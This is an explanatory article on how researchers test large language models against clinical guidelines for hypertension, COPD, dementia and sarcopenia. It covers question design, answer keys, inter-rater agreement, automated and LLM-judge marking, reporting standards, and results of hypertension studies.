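# Testing large language models against clinical guidelines for hypertension, COPD, dementia and sarcopenia

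## What are clinical guidelines, and why test language models against them?

A clinical practice guideline is a set of evidence-based recommendations from an expert body on how to diagnose and treat a condition. Medical societies and national health agencies publish guidelines, and doctors treat them as the closest thing medicine has to an agreed right answer. Researchers now also use them to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They ask a model clinical questions, compare its answers with the guideline and report how often the two agree. Researchers usually call this agreement guideline adherence, the same term they use for doctors.

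Four conditions common in later life have attracted tests of this kind: high blood pressure (hypertension), chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), dementia and sarcopenia.

### Four conditions of later life

Hypertension is blood pressure that stays too high, usually without symptoms. In *Uncontrolled high blood pressure puts over a billion people at risk* (2025), the World Health Organization (WHO) reported that 1.4 billion people had hypertension in 2024 and named it a leading cause of heart attack, stroke, chronic kidney disease and dementia. WHO notes that the test is quick and painless. It is harder to decide whether a high reading in the clinic reflects the patient's usual pressure, whether to start drugs, and how far to lower the pressure in someone frail.

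COPD is a long-term lung disease in which damaged, narrowed airways make it hard to breathe out. It mostly affects people past middle age who have smoked or breathed in smoke and dust for years. A doctor has to confirm it with a breathing test, choose among inhaled drugs, and treat the flare-ups that send many patients to hospital. The main international guidance is the GOLD report, which the Global Initiative for Chronic Obstructive Lung Disease updates regularly.

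Dementia is the name for diseases that progressively damage memory, thinking and behaviour until a person can no longer manage daily life alone. About 57 million people had it in 2021, according to *Evolution of Chatbots as an Educational and Supportive Digital Intervention*, the protocol for a review of chatbots for family carers, and most live at home, cared for by relatives. The doctor must look for the cause, rule out treatable causes and decide whether drugs are worth trying. Much of the rest of the work is advising the family.

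Sarcopenia is the progressive loss of muscle mass, strength and function with age. Tu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Sarcopenia*, report that it affects between 10% and 27% of older adults, a range that partly reflects the different cut-offs studies use. The main treatment is resistance exercise, alongside better nutrition. Drugs have been disappointing so far. In one trial that Tu and colleagues describe, bimagrumab increased lean body mass by 5.2% but did not improve patients' capacity for exercise. A doctor therefore mainly decides whom to test, which of several competing definitions to use, and how much exercise a weak patient can manage.

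These conditions often occur in the same person. Hypertension contributes to dementia, and COPD patients who lose muscle tend to have higher levels of an inflammatory protein. Doctors call having two or more long-term conditions at once multimorbidity, but most guidelines start from a single disease.

### How a panel makes a guideline and grades its advice

*2024 ESC Guidelines for the management of elevated blood pressure and hypertension* (McEvoy, McCarthy and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of a clinical guideline because it describes in some detail how it was developed. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) recruited a task force of clinicians, methodologists and patient representatives, partly through an open call. The task force reviewed the published literature, chiefly clinical trials and pooled analyses of trials, and drew up tables of the evidence early on. It then voted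 on each recommendation, which needed the agreement of at least 75% of the voting members. The society asked members with a declared interest in a topic to abstain. Outside experts reviewed the draft over several rounds without knowing who had written it. The society funded the work itself, with no money from industry.

This process produces a long list of recommendations, each with two grades. The first is the recommendation strength, which is how firmly the panel advises the action. The second is the quality of the evidence. Many guideline bodies assign these grades with a method called GRADE, which rates recommendations as strong or weak and the certainty of the evidence from high to very low. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, cite GRADE as the kind of framework that high-quality guidelines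 typically use. The ESC has its own scale, with set wording for each class of recommendation.

| ESC class | Meaning | Set wording | Example from the 2024 guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Evidence or general agreement that the action helps | "is recommended" | Measuring blood pressure with a validated device |
| IIa | Conflicting evidence or opinion, mostly in favour | "should be considered" | Testing adults with confirmed hypertension for primary aldosteronism, a hormonal cause |
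| IIb | Conflicting evidence or opinion, usefulness less well established | "may be considered" | Renal denervation, which disables nerves near the kidneys, in selected patients |
| III | Evidence or general agreement that the action does not help, or may harm | "is not recommended" | Renal denervation as a first treatment |

Each recommendation has a letter for its level of evidence as well as a class. Level A evidence comes from several randomised trials or a pooled analysis, Level B from one randomised trial or large non-randomised studies, and Level C from expert consensus, small or retrospective studies, or registries.

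The class of a recommendation often does not follow from its level of evidence. McEvoy and colleagues give Class I to repeating kidney tests at least once a year in patients with moderate-to-severe kidney disease, although the evidence is only Level C, presumably because few people would think a trial of such monitoring worth running. *Key Updates to the 2024 ESC Hypertension Guidelines and Future Perspectives* (Burlacu, Kuwabara and colleagues, 2025) records that renal denervation has Level A evidence but only Class IIb for some patients with uncontrolled blood pressure. Trials show that the procedure lowers blood pressure, but none has been large enough to show that it prevents heart attacks and strokes. The ESC panel required evidence of fewer cardiovascular events before a drug or procedure could receive Class I.

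For example, the 2024 panel recommends that patients with a confirmed blood pressure of at least 140/90 mmHg promptly start both lifestyle measures and drugs, whatever their overall cardiovascular risk.

- The patient is an adult whose reading of 140/90 or more has been confirmed, so one high reading at a check-up is not enough.
- The action is lifestyle change and drug treatment together, and promptly.
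- The purpose is to reduce the risk of cardiovascular disease.
- The strength is Class I and the evidence Level A.

A model can get each part wrong separately. It might advise drugs after a single reading, or lifestyle change alone for six months, or present the recommendation as optional. For patients who are 85 or over, markedly frail, or have a short life expectancy or symptomatic drops in blood pressure on standing, the panel says only that treatment "should be considered" from 140/90 (Class IIa, Level B evidence). The same reading therefore calls for firm advice to a fit 70-year-old but a more tentative discussion with a frail 87-year-old.

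### Two ways for guideline text to reach a model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions, and then train it further to answer questions. The training text can include clinical guidelines. The model retains a statistical trace of everything in that text about a subject, rather than a guideline document it can open.

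Models can learn a recommendation well and still be poor at naming the guideline it came from. Tan and colleagues gave eight models conversations in which a guideline recommendation had been used, and asked them to identify it. Depending on the model, they identified the content of 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations, probably because the training text had covered so many guidelines. They gave the correct document title for only 3.6% to 29.7%. The eight models came out between April 2024 and August 2025, so current ones may well do better, but one would expect such a gap from the way models learn from training text.

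What a model retains from training also mixes a guideline with what other people have written about it. In their otherwise careful summary of the ESC document, Burlacu and colleagues write that screening all hypertensive adults for primary aldosteronism "is now recommended", but in the same sentence they grade it Class IIa, which the panel words as "should be considered". They also describe the new treatment target as below 130/80, whereas the panel aims for a systolic pressure (the upper number) of 120 to 129 in patients who tolerate it. A human reader can check the original, but a model working from its training alone has a blend of both versions, along with years of commentary on the 2018 guideline that the 2024 one replaced. If its developers collected the training text before the new guideline appeared, the model has only the old advice.

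The other route is to supply the guideline text with the question. A user can paste in a page, or the chatbot can search the web. Developers can also build this step into a product through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a document store and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then base its answer on the current edition, provided that the software fetches the right passage. A test of a model on its own largely measures what it absorbed in training. Supplying the text makes the result depend more on search and reading, so scores from the two kinds of test should not be compared as if they measured one ability.

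### Why testers choose guidelines, and who is asking

Convenience explains a good deal of the appeal. Guidelines are easy to get hold of: Tan and colleagues gathered 6,115 documents from official websites and guideline platforms, and after removing older and less rigorous ones still had 3,418, from which they extracted 32,155 recommendations. (Easy to read does not always mean free to use. The ESC puts its guidelines online for anyone, but authorises no commercial use and requires written permission for reproduction, which matters to a company that wants to load them into a product.)

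Guidelines are useful for testing a model's medical advice mainly because they carry authority. People are likely to dispute a standard that the tester invents, but a panel has already debated and voted on a guideline's recommendations. Guidelines are also specific enough to test against. A typical recommendation names a patient, an action and a strength, so a tester can turn it into a question and an answer key, the reference answers for marking the model's replies.

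Tan and colleagues excluded consensus statements and position papers, arguing that these often rest on weaker evidence than formal guidelines. A similar rule could exclude much of the guidance on sarcopenia, because its definitions come largely from expert groups' consensus statements.

McEvoy and colleagues state that their guideline does not override a health professional's responsibility to make decisions based on each patient's condition and in consultation with that patient. A model's reply may therefore depart from the guideline and still be good medicine, but a marker using a fixed answer key will count it as an error.

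The tests would matter less if nobody put such questions to a model in earnest, but many people do. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), carried out by the American Medical Association in January and February, 39% of US doctors said they used AI for summaries of medical research and standards of care. The figure in 2024 was 13%. This has become the most common use of AI in their practices, and of everything the survey covers it comes closest to looking up a guideline. (The survey's headline figure of 81% is looser: it includes doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice had. Those actually using at least one came to 72%.)

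Patients also ask chatbots about their health. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a survey in June 2026, found that 34% of adults ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons, and 22% use one to get information about treatments. Among adults under 30, 44% were chatbot health users, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. The people most likely to have one of the four conditions are therefore the least likely to use a chatbot for health. Even so, AARP's *AI & Health* (2026), a survey series from an organisation for older people, found that two in five Americans aged 50 and over who have used AI have asked it a health question.

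Carers may ask on a patient's behalf, which matters most in dementia. Here the numbers are smaller. NORC's *Spotlight on Health* (2025), a survey from a research institute at the University of Chicago, found that 7% of unpaid carers used AI agents such as ChatGPT to support their caring, and a further 10% planned to or were considering it. Only 321 carers answered, so the figure is rough. But the United States has an estimated 63 million adults caring for people with serious health conditions, according to *Prevalence and predictors of artificial intelligence chatbots use for caregiving*, and 7% of that number would be more than four million people. (The two sources do not define a carer in quite the same way.)

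### Recall, application and benefit

A sentence such as "the model follows the guideline" can refer to any of three different achievements.

The simplest is recall, which means reproducing what the document says. A tester might ask at what confirmed blood pressure the 2024 ESC panel recommends drugs regardless of risk. The answer, 140/90 mmHg, is in the text, so a model can get it right without considering a patient.

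Application means working out what the guideline implies for a particular person. Testers usually examine it with a vignette, a short written description of an invented patient. One question in *Adherence of Free-Tier Large Language Models*, a comparison of free chatbots, is whether a 61-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and obesity, whose blood pressure at a routine check-up is 133/69, needs medication under the 2024 ESC guideline. Her reading is below the threshold for hypertension, in a band the panel calls elevated blood pressure, and her diabetes puts her at increased cardiovascular risk. For patients with that combination, the panel recommends three months of lifestyle change, then drugs if the confirmed pressure is still at least 130/80, so a full answer is a conditional yes. A model could recite every recommendation and still go wrong by skipping the three months or overlooking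 what the diabetes implies.

Tan and colleagues found that the same eight models that recognised most of the recommendations gave advice in line with them in only 21.8% to 63.2% of conversations. Vignettes also make guidelines easier to apply than they are in a clinic, because the writer has already collected the relevant facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones. In a clinic, somebody has to find out that the patient has diabetes, or that she gets dizzy when she stands up.

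A language model benefits patients if its use leads to better outcomes, such as fewer strokes, fewer falls or more years living at home. Establishing this requires comparing patients whose care involved the model with similar patients whose care did not, and no set of questions and answers can replace that comparison.

Good guidelines and effective drugs for hypertension have existed for decades, yet WHO reports that just over one in five people with the condition have it under control. Burlacu and colleagues blame patients stopping their treatment, side effects and care that is poorly fitted to the individual. In many poor countries the drugs are not reliably available. McEvoy and colleagues themselves call poor implementation a major challenge. A model's perfect recall of the guideline would not by itself remove any of these obstacles. The model might help with some of them, for example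 by persuading a patient to keep taking the tablets, but a test of guideline adherence would not detect this. The ESC panel would not give a drug a Class I recommendation for lowering blood pressure alone, which is an intermediate measure. A model's guideline score is also an intermediate measure, and its value depends on how closely it tracks patient outcomes.

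## How is a guideline turned into a test, and how are the answers marked?

To test chatbots against a guideline, researchers choose some of its recommendations, write questions about them, set an answer key, ask each model the questions, mark the replies and compare the scores. The result is often a single percentage per model. Decisions at every step affect that percentage, sometimes by more than the difference between two models' scores.

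### Writing the questions and the answer key

A dental study shows unusually clearly how a guideline is turned into questions and an answer key. *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?* (Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu, 2026) tested four chatbots on a guideline for treatments that preserve the living tissue inside a damaged tooth. Two specialists separately identified the guideline's decision points and rewrote each as a yes/no question about a single rule. They merged their lists, settled the differences by discussion and asked a senior colleague to check the wording against the guideline. The final list had 26 questions, and the answer key contained only what the guideline states outright.

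This procedure favours recommendations with clear thresholds, which convert easily into yes/no questions. Advice to weigh the options with the patient is harder to convert, so a test can cover a guideline's numbers well while barely covering the judgement it calls for. The choice of questions also has a large effect on the score. Figures from Güngör Us and colleagues imply that a question one standard deviation harder than average cut the odds of a correct answer about thirteenfold, while switching from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the odds about sixfold. Scores from short tests are also imprecise. A model that gets 80% of 26 questions right could plausibly have scored anywhere from 65% to 95% on another 26 of the same kind.

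The same recommendation can make an easy question or a hard one. For high-risk patients with elevated blood pressure, the ESC panel recommends three months of lifestyle change, then drugs if still needed. A tester could turn this advice into a question in at least four ways.

| Format | Possible question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Does the guideline ever recommend drugs for a patient whose pressure is below 140/90? | Guessing earns half the marks, and the three months never come up |
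| Multiple choice | How long should lifestyle change last before drugs: one, three, six or twelve months? | The model only has to recognise the right answer |
| Open | How should a doctor treat elevated blood pressure in a high-risk patient? | Many wordings are correct, so marking takes judgement |
| Vignette | A 61-year-old woman with diabetes and obesity has a reading of 133/69. Does she need medication? | The answer key must settle how much of a conditional answer earns the mark |

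Models do markedly better on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that medical performance fell by 39.43% when researchers turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. Doctors and patients do not give a chatbot four options to choose from, so a multiple-choice score probably overstates how well the model would do in practice.

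A yes/no answer key usually doesn't record how strong a recommendation is, so a model that turns "may be considered" into an instruction can still earn full marks.

Results can also depend on who writes and marks the test. Kabak, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues (2026), in *FHIR-RAG-MEDS*, built a RAG system and tested it on hypertension, COPD, dementia and sarcopenia. Physicians on the project's evaluation panel wrote about 70 questions with reference answers, and the physicians who assessed the system are co-authors of the paper. This arrangement is common and practical, and the team published its questions, answers and marks for others to check. But someone who wrote a question knows the expected answer and may read it into a vague reply. People who know which guideline passages a system holds may also unintentionally write questions that suit it. Using outside markers who don't know which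 system produced each answer would remove much of this risk.

### Asking a model whose answers vary

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a review of work in radiology, attributes this to the way the software picks each fragment of text partly at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. If a model gives the right advice seven times in ten, a tester who asks only once will record a success or a failure and won't learn how often the model is right.

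Güngör Us and colleagues dealt with this by repeating each question. Two operators with separate accounts put every question to every chatbot in the morning, afternoon and evening for three days, with and without the instruction "You are an experienced endodontist." They opened a new chat each time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. This produced 36 answers per question from each chatbot and 3,744 in all. Accuracy did not differ significantly by day or time of day. The role instruction appeared to help DeepSeek and hurt Gemini, but the difference in its effect between chatbots fell just short of statistical significance.

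Thirty-six answers to one question show how consistently a model handles that question but add nothing about the rest of the guideline. A tester who counts them as independent will report far too much certainty. Güngör Us and colleagues avoided this with a statistical model that groups the answers by question. Many studies ask each question only once. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* tested five chatbots on a vaginal infection and acknowledges that its single round of answers establishes neither a stable ranking nor repeatable performance.

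Researchers who call a model "consistent" usually mean that it gives the same answer when asked the same question again (repeatability). They may instead mean that its answers to related questions are compatible (coherence). A model can be perfectly repeatable without being coherent. For example, its answer might always be that drug treatment should start promptly at a confirmed blood pressure of 140/90, while its advice to a fit 60-year-old with a confirmed 150/95 is always to try six months of dieting first.

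Repeatability is easier to measure than coherence, because the tester only has to ask the same question again. Measuring coherence requires sets of linked questions and a key that specifies which combinations of answers are consistent. Testing with reworded questions is somewhere between the two in difficulty, and it matters because users phrase the same question differently. In *From Molecular Pathways to Artificial Intelligence*, a review covering sarcopenia and osteoporosis, Buccheri, Xourafa and colleagues (2026) point out that a fixed list of questions does not establish how a model responds to repeated or differently phrased prompts. Neither kind of consistency guarantees accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

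### Marking by people

The simplest way to mark an answer is as right or wrong, but this still needs rules for hedged answers. Güngör Us and colleagues counted a reply that was neither yes nor no as wrong unless the intended answer was clear. This keeps marking consistent, but it can penalise a chatbot for saying "it depends" when a careful doctor would say the same.

They also recorded whether each error was a false positive, which endorsed a rule where it did not apply, or a false negative, which rejected a rule that did apply. In hypertension, a false positive might mean giving tablets to someone who does not need them, and a false negative might mean withholding them from someone who does. Two models with equal accuracy can therefore pose different risks to patients.

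Open answers usually call for a graded scale. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, compared three ways of marking whether a medical answer is complete:

- a three-point scale, according to whether the answer omits something of great clinical significance, of little significance, or nothing
- a five-point scale based on how much harm the omission could cause
- a checklist written for the particular question, scored as the share of items the answer covers

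Averages on such scales can hide serious errors. Nine perfect answers and one dangerous one, marked 5 and 1, average 4.6 out of 5.

With a single marker, a reader cannot tell whether another doctor would have given the same marks. With two or more, researchers can report inter-rater agreement, often as Cohen's kappa. Raw percentage agreement is misleading because two markers who pass nearly everything will agree often by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

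κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of answers on which the markers agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes an answer.

Suppose two doctors mark the same 100 answers. They both pass 70, both fail 10 and split on the other 20, with each doctor passing ten that the other fails. They agree on 80 answers, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.80. Each doctor passes 80% of the answers, so by chance they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of them and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes the expected agreement, pₑ, 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By a widely used convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect.

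Kappa also depends on how many answers pass. If the same two doctors had both passed 40 answers and both failed 40, again disagreeing on 20, they would still have agreed 80% of the time, but kappa would be 0.60. As models improve and most answers pass, kappa will tend to fall even if doctors disagree no more often than before. Studies should therefore report raw agreement alongside kappa. For graded scales, researchers often use an intraclass correlation or a weighted kappa, which counts a one-point disagreement less than a three-point one.

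Doctors agree fairly well when they mark medical answers, but far from perfectly. Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians mark answers from five language models to German medical flashcard questions. On the 200 questions that all ten marked, the average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612. The answers were short, and the physicians could see the reference answer as they marked. Agreement would probably be lower on a long reply about a frail patient with three conditions. If one doctor marks two models and their scores differ by a few points, the difference may therefore reflect the doctor's judgement as much as the models' performance.

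### Marking by word overlap

Because doctors' time is expensive, researchers also use software that compares a model's answer with the reference text. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. It divides the length of that sequence by the number of words in the answer (precision) and by the number in the reference (recall), then combines the two into one score between 0 and 1.

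Suppose the reference answer is "start drug treatment after three months of lifestyle change", and a model replaces "after" with "before". This reverses the advice, but eight of the nine words still match in order. Precision and recall are both 8/9, so the score is about 0.89. Another model answers "try diet and exercise first, and add tablets if pressure stays high at 12 weeks". A doctor would accept this as a fair paraphrase, but it scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

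Length also distorts the score. If a thorough 100-word answer contained the whole nine-word reference, recall would be 1 but precision only 0.09, for a combined score of about 0.17. Chatbots tend to write long answers, so a low ROUGE-L score may mostly reflect a short reference.

METEOR is less strict about wording because it also matches words that share a stem or a meaning. It gives more weight to recall and deducts a little when the matching words are scattered. The paraphrase about diet and tablets would still match very little of the reference. The reversed sentence has eight matching words in two unbroken runs, so the deduction is tiny and the original version of METEOR scores it at about 0.88.

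BERTScore compares the meanings of words rather than their spellings. A language model converts each word, in its context, into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. The software pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities. "Tablets" can therefore get credit for matching "drug". But "before" and "after" also occur in very similar contexts, so swapping them probably lowers the score only slightly. Unrelated sentences can also score well above zero, so a BERTScore value is not the percentage of content that is correct.

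Kabak and colleagues used all three measures, with BERTScore as the main measure of meaning. They acknowledge that none measures factual correctness, which they consider the most important property of a clinical answer. The measures can help detect whether a new version of a system has drifted from the guideline's language, but they are poor evidence that its advice is right.

### Marking by another model

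A judge model can in principle detect that "before" reverses the advice. The tester gives it the question, the answer, usually a reference answer, and instructions for marking. Kabak and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for this job. They prompted it to assess whether the response was correct, accurate and factual based on the reference answer, and to give written feedback followed by a whole number from 1 to 5. Other testers have the judge choose the better of two answers, or report whether an answer contains an error.

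A RAG system needs further checks because a bad answer may come from the search or from the writing. RAGAS, a set of measures that rely largely on a judge model, scores the two separately. Four of its measures matter most here.

| Measure | What it assesses | A fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Context precision | Whether the passages the software fetched are relevant, with the useful ones near the top | The search returns pages on blood pressure in pregnancy for a question about an 85-year-old |
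| Context recall | How much of the reference answer the fetched passages support | The search misses the passage on frailty |
| Faithfulness | What share of the statements in the answer the fetched passages support | The model adds a dose that appears in no passage |
| Answer correctness | How closely the answer matches the reference, in its facts and in overall meaning | The answer gives the wrong threshold |

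If an answer makes four statements and the passages support three, its faithfulness is 0.75. Faithfulness measures only whether the passages support the answer, and the passages may be out of date or wrong for the patient, so an answer that accurately repeats a superseded guideline scores 1. Answer correctness is closest to what a doctor would want to know, but it mixes factual agreement with general similarity, so part of the score has the same weakness as BERTScore. The search measures do not apply to a model that retrieves no passages, so Kabak and colleagues applied RAGAS to their own system but not to the models they compared it with.

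### How far judge models agree with doctors

Judge models do best when the question has a short, definite answer. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician checked a judge model's marking of diagnoses in 200 cases and agreed with 96.5% of it. The best of nine judges that Philipp and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' consensus, while individual physicians reached 0.709 against their colleagues. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment Between User-Generated Ophthalmology Questions*, a judge agreed with a senior eye doctor about accuracy (kappa = 0.788) more closely than a junior doctor did (kappa = 0.664).

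Judges are much weaker at detecting what an answer leaves out. In the same ophthalmology study, kappa between the judge and the senior doctor fell to 0.436 for completeness, below the 0.572 between the two doctors. DeLucia and colleagues found worse results when they tested three judge models on answers to patients' questions. They measured how often a judge would rank a complete answer above an incomplete one, where 0.5 is chance, and scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. On questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, where clinicians had marked the omissions directly, no judge scored above 0.56. Finer marking scales and worked examples made the judges flag more answers as incomplete but did not help them identify which answers were incomplete. Even when judge and clinician both marked an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's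 reason was a missing warning about weights that might fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the judge's was a missing warning about pre-eclampsia.

This weakness matters especially for guideline tests because so many errors in applying a guideline are omissions, such as leaving out the three months of lifestyle change, the need to confirm a reading, or the exception for frail patients. A detailed reference answer should help, since the judge can check for each listed element instead of having to identify the elements itself.

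Judges' marks also shift for reasons unrelated to medicine. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges with expert panels on German hospital documents. When the researchers swapped the order of two texts, each judge reversed between 17% and 34% of its choices. All six favoured text written by a language model. Experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, but the judge the researchers chose for its good alignment with experts did so in only 66.3%. Replacing the experts with this judge changed 57.2% of the ratings, some by only a single step, and 41.7% of the winners in paired comparisons. This judge also tended to rate texts as more accurate than the experts did. Another judge caught the most errors but still missed about 10% of the major and critical ones.

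A judge may also share the blind spots of the model it marks. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, argue that models trained on the same data will miss the same errors, and that ordinary agreement statistics cannot distinguish accurate marking from shared mistakes. Kabak and colleagues say Prometheus 2 is based on Llama 3.1 8B, which also writes their system's answers. The reference answer in the prompt gives some protection, but mostly on the points it covers. In Philipp and colleagues' study, four of five models gave their own answers higher ratings than unrelated judges did. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare (2026)*, another review, adds that judges sometimes invent flaws in the answers they mark.

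More detailed instructions can make an LLM judge more or less accurate, so a tester cannot assume that a prompt that worked on one task will work on another. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a GPT-4o judge whose average error on a scale from 0 to 3 fell from 1.20 to 0.62 as its developers added examples and scoring guidelines. That judge also identified some mistakes that human reviewers had missed. But in Pakull and colleagues' audit, detailed rules made every judge's scores less accurate.

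Most of this evidence comes from inexpensive or open-weight judges, and stronger models may well mark better. It is sensible to have a judge mark every answer, have doctors mark a sample, and publish the agreement between them. But of the 49 healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 13 involved no human experts, and 36 did not test the judge for bias. Judges also rarely decline to mark an answer. In Philipp and colleagues' study, seven of the nine judges declined in no more than 0.51% of cases, whereas physicians declined more often as the questions grew harder.

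### Reporting standards and ageing results

Two checklists now set out what such studies should disclose. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) presents TRIPOD-LLM, which covers medical research with language models generally and has 19 main items and 50 subitems. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, which is specific to chatbots that give health advice and has 12 items and 39 subitems.

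CHART and TRIPOD-LLM both call for the exact model version, the prompts and an account of how the researchers judged the answers. CHART also calls for the full text of every answer and the date, city and country of each query. Researchers following it must state whether each prompt had its own chat session and whether the markers knew which chatbot they were marking. TRIPOD-LLM calls for the markers' qualifications, the instructions they received and the level of agreement between markers.

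The new standards were needed because fewer than 40% of the 137 chatbot studies that Huo and colleagues reviewed from the first year after ChatGPT's release reported basic details such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions. Uptake is uneven. Of eight studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of chatbots for cancer patients, one cited TRIPOD-LLM and none gave its prompts in full. Neither checklist grades quality, so a study with a single marker and 20 easy questions can comply with every item, although readers will at least be able to see these weaknesses.

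The date of testing matters because the models change. Güngör Us and colleagues put their questions to GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and their paper appeared seven months later, on 7 June 2026, which is not slow for a medical journal. Philipp and colleagues released their study the next month. They marked answers from older models such as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though they had already used GPT-5.6 Sol to help draw a diagram. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of advice on vitamin D, notes that the same chatbot may run on different models over time, so an unchanged name does not guarantee an unchanged model.

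A published score shows how one model performed on the days it was tested, and often few people still use that model. The questions and answer key stay useful for longer, because anyone can give them to a newer model until the guideline changes. But once a test is online, developers may collect it along with other training text, and a later model may score well because it was trained on the answers.

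## How well do models follow hypertension guidelines?

Two studies tested chatbots on the 2024 ESC guideline for blood pressure. Cardiologists in one study judged about half of the answers accurate, while a physician in the other judged about four in five correct. Part of that difference probably comes from how the researchers ran the tests. Some of the answers the physician faulted also agree with the guideline.

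### Thresholds in the 2024 European guideline

McEvoy and colleagues sort adults into three blood pressure categories. The cut-offs are slightly lower for readings taken at home, where people tend to be more relaxed than in a clinic.

| Category | In the clinic (mmHg) | At home (mmHg) | Drug treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-elevated | Below 120 and below 70 | Below 120 and below 70 | None, for lack of evidence |
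| Elevated | 120–139 or 70–89 | 120–134 or 70–84 | Only for people at high cardiovascular risk, from 130/80, after a trial of lifestyle change |
| Hypertension | 140 or more, or 90 or more | 135 or more, or 85 or more | Promptly, together with lifestyle change |

The middle category was new in 2024, and it causes most of the difficulty in tests. Lowering blood pressure prevents heart attacks and strokes in this range too, but the average person's risk is too low to justify giving everyone drugs, so doctors have to pick out the people at high risk. A person normally counts as high risk if they have any one of moderate or severe kidney disease, established cardiovascular disease, diabetes, inherited high cholesterol or organ damage from high blood pressure. But for people under 60 with type 2 diabetes, the panel advises doctors to consider also checking that the ten-year risk of a heart attack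 or stroke is at least 10%.

Everyone else in the elevated range needs a similar calculation. Practice Nurse's *ESC hypertension guidelines 2024* (2024), a summary for nurses in general practice, notes that the standard European calculator uses age, sex, smoking, systolic pressure and cholesterol. A model cannot do this calculation if the vignette leaves out the cholesterol result.

*European Hypertension Guidelines* is a review that compares the ESC's advice with that of the European Society of Hypertension. According to the review, high-risk patients start drug treatment if their blood pressure is still at least 130/80 mmHg after the three months of lifestyle change, even if they have not kept the changes up. For systolic pressure between 120 and 129 mmHg, the ESC prefers more intensive lifestyle measures.

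The pressure at which treatment starts also differs from the target pressure. The usual target for patients on drugs is 120–129/70–79, whether their systolic pressure started at 135 or 165. The target is looser for people who are 85 or over, markedly frail or dizzy on standing. An ESC guideline from 2021 accepted a systolic pressure of 130 to 139 as a first step, so a treated patient at 135 was doing acceptably. McEvoy and colleagues write that they hope doctors will no longer consider this reasonable. A model that learned mostly from older text could easily give the 2021 answer.

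### Half right in one test, four-fifths in another

In an early test, Kusunose and colleagues asked ChatGPT questions from the Japanese Society of Hypertension's 2019 guideline. According to *ChatHTN* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT answered 80% of one group of questions correctly but only 36% of another.

For *A Multidimensional Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses*, Böyük, Karahan Gün and colleagues (2026) wrote 75 questions on the 2024 ESC guideline. Nineteen dealt with measurement and diagnosis, and the rest with risk, lifestyle, drugs and special situations such as treatment-resistant hypertension. In March 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question once, in a new chat. Two cardiologists separately passed or failed every answer on five criteria. They agreed well (kappa = 0.82) before settling their differences.

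| Share of answers that passed | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.3% | 58.7% | 60.0% |
| Clinical relevance | 69.3% | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| Completeness | 46.7% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Free of bias and misinformation | 33.3% | 32.0% | 28.0% |
| Consistency across related questions | 46.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |

An answer counted as accurate if it agreed with the ESC's recommendation, whatever its wording, so an answer with an outdated target failed. All three chatbots gave relevant answers more often than accurate ones. The totals imply that at least 15 of GPT-4o's 75 answers gave practical, usable advice that did not match the guideline. A hurried reader would probably act on such advice.

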